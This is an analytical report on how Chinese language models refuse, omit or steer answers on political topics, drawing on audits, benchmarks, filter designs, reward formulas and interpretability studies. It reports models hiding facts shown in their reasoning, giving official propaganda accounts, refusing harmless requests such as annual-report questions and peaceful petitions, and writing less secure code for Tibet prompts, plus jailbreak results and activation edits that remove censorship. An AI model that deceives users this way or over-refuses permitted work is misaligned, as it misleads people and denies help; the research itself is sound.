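| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The model learns to refuse or to give the official account | Methods and broad safety categories | Which political answers earn a reward | Yes |
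| Visible reasoning | Facts appear here that the answer leaves out | Some models display it | Why the facts drop out | Yes |
| Answer | A refusal, a steered answer or a plain one | Results on general safety tests | How much political steering there is | Yes |
| Provider-level filter | The service blocks the question or withdraws the answer | DeepSeek's keyword check and review | The political keywords | No |

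### Training data

A model that has read nothing about an event can't describe it reliably, so a developer could limit the student's answer by choosing what goes into training. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It describes filtering web pages to remove auto-generated and templated text, but doesn't describe filtering them for political content.

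Political filtering of training data is still likely, because the national standard's 5% limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content could rule out forums that frankly discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Outsiders don't know how strictly DeepSeek or its competitors apply the rule. A model could also learn the official account even if its developer filters nothing, because censors have already removed many of the alternatives from the Chinese web.

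### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After this initial training, developers fine-tune the model on sample answers. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates many of the model's answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At this stage the model can learn whether to refuse the student, answer her plainly or give her the official account.

Alibaba's Qwen team has published some of the tools for such training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes filter models that label prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its "Politically Sensitive Topics" harm category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Read literally, that definition excludes a truthful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but the people who label the examples decide what counts as false.

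The team's test results suggest that its labels differ from those used elsewhere. On the team's own set of 1,412 Chinese political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 out of 100 on F1, which rewards a filter for catching harmful items without flagging harmless ones. Seven filters from other developers scored between 5.7 and 48.3. All seven did better on other Chinese prompts, so language alone can't explain the gap. Qwen3Guard also had an advantage because it was trained on the team's own definitions.

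Some Chinese safety tests treat an official position as the safe answer. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question on the sovereignty of Ren'ai Reef, which China and the Philippines both claim. The evaluators counted DeepSeek-V3's choice as a misjudgment and accepted the response of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, as safe, although R1 didn't choose an option. Training a model to do well on this test would also train it towards China's territorial claim.

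The Qwen team also used its filter as a scoring system for reinforcement learning. If *h* is a separate model's rating of how helpful an answer is, the reward is:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,h) & \text{if the model refuses}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An unsafe answer with a helpfulness rating of 3 therefore scores −10, a refusal scores −5 or less, and a safe answer with a rating of 2 scores 2. In its non-reasoning mode, the small model Qwen3-4B refused 12.9% of test prompts before this training and 5.3% afterwards, while the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% to 98.1%. When the team rewarded safety alone, the model refused 96.6% of the time.

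These experiments used general harmful requests, not political questions. If a developer applied the same reward to the student's question, with a filter that labeled independent accounts of 1989 unsafe, a plain answer would score worst and a refusal second worst. The model would therefore learn to give a fluent official account.

### The reasoning and the answer

R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, displays its reasoning before it answers. If the killings appear in the reasoning but not in the answer, the omission can't be due to the model's training data.

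Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions of this kind. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed.

Twelve topics got no reply. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and nothing for the other eight. On another 72 topics, R1's answer contained none of the topic words that had appeared in its reasoning. Neither outcome occurred with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China.

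To measure omissions, the researchers defined a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance}=\frac{\text{number of topic words in the answer}}{\text{number of topic words in the reasoning}}\times 100$$

For instance, the student's topic might be the words "Beijing", "1989", "army" and "protesters". If all four appear in the reasoning but only "Beijing" appears in the answer, the score is 1/4 × 100 = 25. All 72 answers scored 0.

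The score measures vocabulary, so it can miss steering. An answer claiming that the army protected the protesters in Beijing in 1989 would score 100, while an honest answer that used synonyms might score much lower. The 72 cases are good evidence of evasion, but they can't show how often R1 gives an official account using the topic's usual vocabulary.

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. For 52 of the topics about specific events, V3 used the word "transparency" and R1 didn't. This comparison is weaker because V3 was trained differently and might use different words on any subject.

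Since the audit used DeepSeek's API, it can't fully separate the model from the service. The four errors clearly came from a filter, and the eight empty replies probably did too. The other 72 look more like trained behavior, because R1 produced both reasoning and an answer.

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested V3 outside DeepSeek's own service, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 also produced refusals and stock praise of China, but at a much lower rate. Some of this behavior therefore seems to be in V3's weights. R1 and V3 share a base model, so R1's later training may have added more. The test exaggerates the difference between the models, though, because it used only prompts that R1 had censored.

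### The provider-level filter

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a filter that compares each user question with a keyword list. If a question matches, the service sends it and the answer to DeepSeek-V3 along with eleven safety rules, and V3's review determines whether the service retracts the exchange.

One rule requires responses to "comply with relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". None of the rules mentions the Party, 1989 or Taiwan, and DeepSeek describes the keywords only as common terms from ethical and safety scenarios. If the keyword list includes "June 4", the service could remove the student's answer under the rule on local policies. Outsiders can only infer whether this happens from how the service behaves.

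In DeepSeek's own safety test, the filter reduced R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised its refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. The test covered discrimination, crime, harmful behavior and ethics, so it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks political questions.

Filters can also work while the model is still writing. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as it appears, which would let a service cut off its answer to the student mid-sentence. The Qwen team released it for anyone to use, but Alibaba may or may not run it on its own chatbot.

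### From refusing to steering

Two studies of Alibaba's open-weight models found that newer versions steer their answers more, although the studies differ on when refusals fell. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested nine models from several developers on 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda that denies established facts).

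In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can read images as well as text. Their prompts, in Chinese and English, mostly asked the models to describe politically sensitive pictures. Two AI judges checked whether each response advanced the Chinese government's account.

| Qwen generation | Refusals (Frank) | Average steering score (Frank) | Refusals (Yang and colleagues) | Steered responses (Yang and colleagues) |
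|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Not tested | Not tested | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.2% | 4.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 4.83 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 5.00 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank's percentages are imprecise because one refusal out of 16 changes the rate by about 6 points. The 0% also depends partly on how one defines a refusal, because two of the larger Qwen3.5 model's answers were short scripts that the judge found refusal-like. The steering score had little room to rise from 4.33 because the scale ends at 5. In a related test, the same AI judge labeled 43 answers evasive, but a human rater agreed on only 14.

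Yang and colleagues had 2,412 responses for each generation, and three human experts labeled a sample of 200 from the whole study. The AI judges missed more than half of the steered responses that the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table. The Qwen models also differ in size and design as well as in training. The newest one wrote about four times as much as the oldest, which gave it more room to include official language.

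Because steering has increased, counting only refusals is misleading. For example, an old model might refuse 25 of 100 political questions, steer on 60 and answer 15 plainly, while its successor refuses none, steers on 85 and answers 15 plainly. The successor would look much better by refusal count, but users would get no more plain answers. They would also lose the warning to look elsewhere that a refusal provides.

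Automatic tests also often miss steered responses. Yang and colleagues found that a detector based on typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of steered responses. To find steering, an evaluator has to compare each answer with the known facts.

A developer could produce this change with a reward like the Qwen team's, and the national standard's limit on refusals gives companies a reason to do so. But Alibaba has not confirmed that it trained Qwen3.5 on political questions in this way.

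### Changing the models from inside

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for political behavior in a model's internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a tool to break these lists into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea, and used it to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

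Researchers found a feature in Qwen, with no direct counterpart in Llama, that they called "CCP alignment". Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Turning the feature up made the model produce propaganda-like text, and turning it down made its answer more truthful. The effect held on average across 30 prompts, and the answers stayed coherent. The same change had almost no effect on Llama.

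The broad feature appeared in every training run of the tool, but narrower features for the official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad appeared less consistently.

They also found a "CCP alignment" feature in a small DeepSeek model. Turning it up produced propaganda-like answers again, and turning it down removed the censorship. But DeepSeek made this model by training a version of Qwen3-8B on R1's outputs, so the finding doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. The full-size R1 may work differently.

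These experiments show that the feature affects the model's output, and that Qwen can give a more truthful answer without learning new facts. They don't show how the feature arose, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether it came from deliberate training or from the data.

Frank used a blunter method. For each model, he calculated the average difference between its internal state on politically sensitive prompts and on matched ordinary ones. He then subtracted this political direction while the model was answering:

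$$h'=h-\alpha(h\cdot v)v$$

*h* is the internal state, *v* is the political direction (scaled to length one) and *α* is the strength of the change. Setting *α* = 1 removes the political component. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing at *α* = 8, but that setting reverses the component's sign and makes it seven times its original size.

After this treatment, only 1% of Qwen's 96 answers across the strengths tested were accurate, and 39% described another event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores its political control and its factual knowledge close together. But Jiralerspong and Bricken got more truthful answers from the same model by changing a single feature, so the errors may have come from Frank's method.

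The results for his other three models are also weaker than his summary suggests. He reports that removing the direction produced accurate answers, but accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four.

### Blocked annual reports and weaker code

Political controls can interfere with work that has nothing to do with politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked models basic questions about 495 company annual reports, such as how fast revenue had grown. Each prompt included extracts from the report, so the document could trigger a filter even if the question was harmless.

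Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. They returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which Qiu and colleagues had also received. Zhipu's GLM-5 refused to answer questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, apparently because the company's report mentioned that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business.

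Refusals like these were rare. Eight Chinese models refused in 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08%), and no model from another country refused at all. For a bank that analyzes thousands of companies, the low rate may matter less than where the refusals occur, because they would cluster around Chinese state companies and firms that mention Hong Kong.

Such refusals can come from the service rather than the model. Moonshot's own API refused 20 further questions sent to Kimi K2.6, including six about Nintendo with no apparent political content. Spörer then sent the same questions through another company's service that connected to Moonshot's systems, and the model answered all 20. A test through an intermediary can therefore miss a filter that a direct customer would encounter.

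In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a problem with R1's code that is harder to notice than a refusal. About 19% of the programs R1 wrote had severe security flaws when the prompts contained no political wording. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so DeepSeek's filter could not have caused the difference.

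CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write worse code for certain groups. It suggested that political training might have unintentionally led the model to associate these subjects with negative behavior in general. The finding covers one model, and the explanation is a guess. A replication could swap Tibet for a place of similar size and wealth without the political associations, and run the same prompts on models from several countries.

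### What users inherit with the weights

Someone who downloads a Chinese model can't simply delete its political training. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to remove.

R1 is much less safe without the provider's filter. DeepSeek tested the model with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of them without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek advises developers who run the weights to add a similar filter. The company in São Paulo could copy DeepSeek's rules on weapons and cybercrime and leave out the one on local policies.

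Retraining can change the model's own behavior, but how much work this takes depends on which facts its weights already contain. If they contain the facts about 1989, training on examples of plain answers may be enough to get the model to state them. The audit of R1's reasoning and the experiments on Qwen suggest this is true for at least some well-known events. If the developer filtered an event out of the training data, whoever retrains the model will have to supply the missing facts or connect the model to a search engine.

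If a company also publishes the base model, the version before fine-tuning, others can fine-tune it on sample answers they choose themselves. The Qwen team used one of its base models to generate unsafe examples for its filter, because its finished models rarely produced any. But a base model still has the gaps and slant of its training data, and turning it into a useful assistant takes much more work.

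Retraining can also have unwanted effects, such as making a model more willing to help with a cyberattack, so developers need to retest general safety afterwards. They also need to check the content of political answers as well as the number of refusals. A model retrained on a few hundred questions about 1989 might answer those questions plainly and still call the detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers".

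## What Chinese models say, and what explains it

Chinese developers serve the mainland public under the same content rules, yet their models differ widely in how often they refuse political questions or steer the answers. These differences help separate the possible causes of this behavior, which include regulation, censored training data, the companies' commercial choices and state ownership.

### Nine models and 145 questions

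*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, nearly all in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event or organization. Some concern events censored on Chinese social media. Others cover topics from Human Rights Watch reports, or from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015.

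They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they got somewhat fewer responses from Ernie Bot. A response counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". It counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. For instance, the key facts about Gao Yu were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

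| Model | Origin | Version | Refusals in Chinese | Completely inaccurate answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2023 | 2.8% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | About 2% | About 10% |
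| Llama 2 | United States | 2023 | 1.3% | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% | 6–7% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | About 0% | 8% |

Even ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often, refused more than three times as often as the American model that refused most. But GPT-4 gave completely inaccurate answers slightly more often than BaiChuan or ChatGLM, so an inaccuracy rate of 8% or 10% may reflect ordinary gaps in a model's knowledge of obscure events.

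This excuse works less well for Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. BaiChuan refused 60% of the time but had an inaccuracy rate of only 8%, so Pan and Xu can't have counted refusals as inaccurate answers. DeepSeek therefore either refused or got the answer completely wrong at least half the time.

Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way. Another described internet censorship as lawful management that creates a "clean space", without mentioning the blocking system known as the Great Firewall. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Of these wrong answers, the first two look like steering, but a weak model could simply have invented the Liu Xiaobo biography.

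Pan and Xu also report that Chinese models gave shorter answers, but this is weaker evidence. With refusals removed, DeepSeek's answers averaged roughly 400 characters, about the same as GPT-4's, according to figures in the paper's supplement. Much of the remaining difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models comes from GPT-4o, whose answers averaged nearly 1,000 characters.

The study is observational, and Pan and Xu warn that it does not show that regulation caused the differences. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often Chinese models refuse today.

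### Newer models

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for models from July 2026. It tests whether a model will write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. A model might decline because it recognizes propaganda or because it avoids politics, so the researchers added two control sets. One contains 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and the other contains 50 factually based claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests.

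| Model | Wrote posts on uncontroversial facts | Wrote posts critical of China | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 62% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |

Part of Kimi K3's drop comes from a filter on Moonshot's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China and returned an error message. Even if the model had written all 55 posts, its rate would have been only about 52%, still far below 88%. The rest of the drop probably comes from the model itself.

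Surprisingly, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 dropped less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But every prompt was in English, and an earlier Zhipu model behaved very differently in Chinese. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, reports an experiment in which four Chinese models answered 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. Many of the questions had nothing to do with China. An AI judge scored how far each answer gave Beijing's official positions instead of discussing the country.

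On the ten most sensitive topics, GLM-5 did this substantially in 8% of its English answers and 62% of its Mandarin ones. The figures were 41% and 83% for Kimi K2.5, and 35% and 75% for DeepSeek V3.2. When asked in English how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 stayed at around 14% in both languages, but it was the strictest of the four on Taiwan, giving the official line in 97.5% of its answers, including one about food. So which Chinese model looks most restricted depends on the subject and the language.

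These percentages are rough because CEIAS ran each question only once. It also sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies, and a host could have added its own instructions.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) gives the clearest picture of what Chinese models avoid. It uses 216 requests on 18 policy topics, each from an ordinary citizen who wants help with a peaceful, lawful political activity. The requests vary one detail at a time. The activity takes place in China, in a foreign democracy or in invented towns. The citizen either supports or opposes a government policy, and wants either to organize other people or to research and write alone.

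The Chinese group was Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The American group was GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Type of request (in English) | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in invented towns | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organizing other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
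| Researching or writing alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The requests in the first three rows differ only in the city names and the word for the government. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused the same help for Chinese cities and recommended official channels instead. General caution about politics can't explain this difference, because the activity was identical.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about a foreign democracy shrank from about 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often evaded requests without refusing them, which they did in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only refusals would make the models' behavior in Chinese look better than it was, as it would for the Qwen models that moved from refusing to steering.

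The same study does not show that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. Liu and colleagues also compared 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections or persecuting minorities, with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to split the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large, and the difference disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini. American companies also train their models to refuse many of these requests, so the Chinese models differ in how they treat activity in China.

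### American models and authoritarian leaders

American models refused almost a quarter of the requests set in China, even though no Chinese regulator approves these models. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a similar reluctance in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

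The ten models behind these averages included DeepSeek, which could have raised the average for restrictive countries. Even so, the averages are sometimes taken as a finding about American models alone. Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, opens by attributing the result to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

DeepSeek probably can't account for the whole gap. If one of the ten models was DeepSeek's, and it refused every request about restrictive countries and none about freer ones, the other nine would still have refused about 27% and 16%, respectively. Osmonbekov also reports more reluctance to criticize Xi Jinping than Donald Trump in some American models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and wrote all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five about Xi.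 Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material about any country, so the reluctance is far from universal among American models.

Five requests per leader is a small sample, and the Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. Some refusals cited local laws against insulting a monarch or warned that protesters could come to harm. A model's explanation of its own refusal isn't reliable, but ordinary safety training could plausibly teach models to refuse requests that might endanger the user, which would also lead to more refusals about countries where protest is dangerous.

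American models are much less restrictive when someone simply wants information. GPT-4o answered practically all of Pan and Xu's questions, and most American models in the InfoOps test wrote most of the posts critical of China. The comparison weakens any claim that only Chinese models are restrictive, but the difference is still large. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised refusals by 62 points in the Chinese models and 23 in the American ones. If the American figure is a fair guide to what happens without Chinese regulation, roughly 39 points of the Chinese models' increase remain to be explained.

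Models from other countries also leave things out. Lijffijt, De Bie and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. They found refusals and omissions in all three groups, most of which reflected conditions in the developer's home country.

### Censored training data

A model could favor Beijing even if its developer never thought about politics, because its training data might include text from state-controlled media. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or had approved for a propaganda app. They then searched for overlapping text in CulturaX, a public dataset that developers use for training.

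About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese portion and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, because other sites copy the text. A developer who excluded official websites would therefore still train on most of the matching documents.

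The researchers gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on such text. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the version with the most training on scripted articles described China as a democracy.

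Commercial American models show signs of the same influence. Waight and colleagues asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English, and had an AI judge choose the answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions. The judge chose the Chinese answer 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Human raters who didn't know which answer was which chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer 75% of the time, but only about half the time for questions unrelated to China.

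The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models' answers in that language were more favorable, relative to English, in countries with a less free press. This is a correlation, and American companies don't disclose their training data, so only the study's extra training of Llama directly shows cause and effect.

Both research teams also tested GPT-4o. It gave more favorable answers in Chinese but refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions. Censored training data can apparently change a model's tone without making it refuse, so it probably doesn't fully explain refusals on the scale of BaiChuan's or DeepSeek's.

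Pan and Xu tried to test the role of training data by asking their questions in both Chinese and English. If Chinese training text were the main cause of refusals, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models they compared refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

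The test has a weakness, since training in one language can affect a model's answers in another. When Waight and colleagues gave Llama extra training in Chinese, its English answers changed somewhat too. In CEIAS's results, language also seems to matter more for steering than for refusals. GLM-5's rise from 8% to 62% could come from state media in its Chinese training data, but Zhipu may also have concentrated its political fine-tuning on Chinese, the language of most of its domestic users.

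*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the opposite pattern on Taiwan. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, put ten questions about the island's status to 17 models. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and one in English, while an older Qwen and Kimi K2.5 each passed one more question in Chinese than in English. Ko suspects that the developers deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners. However, the Chinese prompts used the traditional characters standard in Taiwan, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese writing. With only ten questions, this explanation is at least as good as Ko's.

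Missing information is an even weaker explanation for the collective-action results. Kimi explained how to organize a petition in Canada, so it had the information needed to help with one in China, though its training text might have taught it that petitions are dangerous there.

### Regulation

In a report on its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, which Pan and Xu quote, the CAC said that Baichuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. Other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic content. The Baichuan change directly links the regulator to what goes into a Chinese model, but it can't explain the model's 60% refusal rate, because Pan and Xu measured that on a 2023 version, which predates the campaign.

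Their comparison of questions by sensitivity provides broader evidence. Of the 145 questions, 30 cover subjects that Chinese people can discuss or that the government publicizes, such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 revolution and the law against domestic violence. The Chinese models refused these far less often than the others, and the gap with American models narrowed. They refused most often on democratic movements, and rarely on leaders and policies. Weak technology or a general preference for short answers would not explain this pattern.

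But Pan and Xu chose the 30 questions partly by checking that Baidu's censored search results included information on them. So the comparison shows that the models' limits resemble those of the Chinese internet. Censored training data could produce some of that resemblance without any political fine-tuning.

The timing of releases also fits regulation as an explanation, but only loosely. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, was based on a version released before the Interim Measures took effect on August 15, 2023. The other three came later and refused at least three times as often, while American models changed little over the same period. But the comparison includes only one Chinese model from before the rules, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness instead. Zhipu's later models support that possibility, since they were still unusually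 open in English nearly three years after the rules took effect.

The most specific evidence that regulation explains the models' behavior comes from requests to organize support for the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media, which Liu and colleagues set out to extend, found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilize people. The CAC's filing rule similarly covers services with "social mobilization capabilities".

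Chinese models follow this pattern closely. They refused 24% of requests to write something in support of a government policy, and 54% of requests to organize other people in support of it. In American models, going from writing to organizing raised refusals by only about 7 points. Chinese models even refused requests to organize support for the government more often than requests to criticize it without organizing anyone (42%). Their developers may have absorbed the censors' fear of crowds, since a developer that only wanted to please the government would have little reason to refuse its supporters.

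Liu and colleagues don't claim that regulation caused this pattern, and their experiment can't show when the models acquired it. A model might have learned from the Chinese web that rallies of any kind are a sensitive subject. Still, regulation explains more of the results than censored data does, because it can account for both the refusals and the tone.

Companies subject to the same rules differ widely, and regulation doesn't explain why. BaiChuan refused nearly twice as often as Ernie Bot, and GLM was more open in English than Kimi or DeepSeek. The rules set a minimum that a service must meet in China, and how far a company goes beyond it is partly a business decision.

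### Commercial choice

A company might keep its chatbot away from politics even without rules, because offending customers is bad for business. The results for less sensitive questions are evidence against a general reluctance to discuss politics, but companies might still avoid only the subjects likely to cause a scandal. In China, such a scandal is also likely to attract the regulator's attention, so the commercial and regulatory motives are hard to separate.

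Commercial reasoning is easier to see where companies block more than the rules seem to require. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong. Probably no official wanted that refusal. But annoying a tourist harms the company much less than giving an answer that gets the service into trouble, and blocking too much takes less work than judging each case.

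Liu and colleagues found further support for this when they tested Chinese models, which refused 42% of requests that criticized a government policy but involved no organizing. The researchers then asked the models to classify requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and 95% of the time they correctly classified such criticism as harmless to public order, by which the researchers meant that it mobilized no one. These models were therefore refusing requests of a kind they could usually recognize as harmless. A developer unsure what officials will prohibit could easily produce this result by training its model to refuse anything close to what they might.

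English-language answers may also reflect commercial choices, because the Interim Measures don't cover services available only abroad. A company could offer foreign customers a model with less political training, but building and maintaining a second version would cost more than using one model everywhere. That may be why DeepSeek and Kimi keep so many restrictions in English.

Zhipu's models seem to differ, with few restrictions in English and many in Chinese. The company may have decided that foreign customers would pay for plain answers. The difference may also be unintentional, if Zhipu's English training data was less political or its fine-tuning was mostly in Chinese. Zhipu has not explained it.

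### Ownership

The two tests that can be matched to ownership records don't show stricter models at companies with larger state holdings. One would expect that pattern if state shareholders made models more restrictive.

| Test | Model and company | State holding around that time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | DeepSeek, 2025 version | No outside investors | 36% refusals |
| Pan and Xu | ChatGLM (Zhipu), 2023 version | Links to Tsinghua University; size of any stake in 2023 not established | 10% refusals |
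| Pan and Xu | BaiChuan and Ernie Bot, 2023 versions | Not established | 60% and 32% refusals |
| InfoOps Bench, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 0.28%, bought in June 2026 | Drops of 78 and 55 points |
| InfoOps Bench, July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 18.1%, all indirect | Drop of 64 points |
| InfoOps Bench, July 2026 | GLM 5.2 (Zhipu) | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua, in January 2026 | Drop of 7 points |

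DeepSeek is the most informative case because it clearly had no outside investors in 2025. Yet its model refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's questions and had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers. Even with so few models to compare, this one case is enough to show that a company can build a heavily restricted model without an outside state shareholder.

ChatGLM seems to be the opposite case, a state-linked company whose model seldom refuses, but the evidence is weaker. The figures for state and university holdings in Zhipu, its developer, come from a January 2026 prospectus, published more than two years after the ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested. Tsinghua's stake probably dates from Zhipu's beginnings at the university, but the government's 4.9% may be more recent. That version also predates the Interim Measures, so its low refusal rate can't show how a state-linked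 company behaves once the rules apply.

GLM 5.2 avoids that problem, because Zhipu built it under the current rules, when the company had known state shareholders. In English it was the least restricted Chinese model in the InfoOps test, while DeepSeek, which has a far smaller state holding, had the most restricted. The national AI fund had been a DeepSeek shareholder for only a few weeks when Quelle and colleagues ran the test, so it is unlikely to have influenced how DeepSeek trained V4. Moonshot has the largest state holding of the three, and its Kimi K3 fell between the two DeepSeek models. The percentages measure different things, but no reasonable adjustment would put the three companies in the order the ownership explanation predicts.

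ByteDance and Alibaba both have golden shares, but these don't predict the results either. When Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to classify political requests, ByteDance's Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, always on requests to organize people in China. Alibaba's Qwen never refused, and neither did DeepSeek or Kimi. A golden share may matter at ByteDance and not at Alibaba, but the difference could just as well come from ByteDance's long experience of policing news and video.

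Ownership could still have an effect that this comparison doesn't show. Three companies can be ordered from most to least restricted in only six ways, so even if the order had matched state ownership perfectly, that would have happened by chance one time in six. Pan and Xu's 100 conversations per question make each model's refusal rate more precise, but they don't add companies to the comparison. Larger differences in training could also hide a modest effect of state shareholders. If the national fund's arrival made DeepSeek's models 3 points more restrictive, a gap of 50 points or more between DeepSeek and Zhipu would conceal it.

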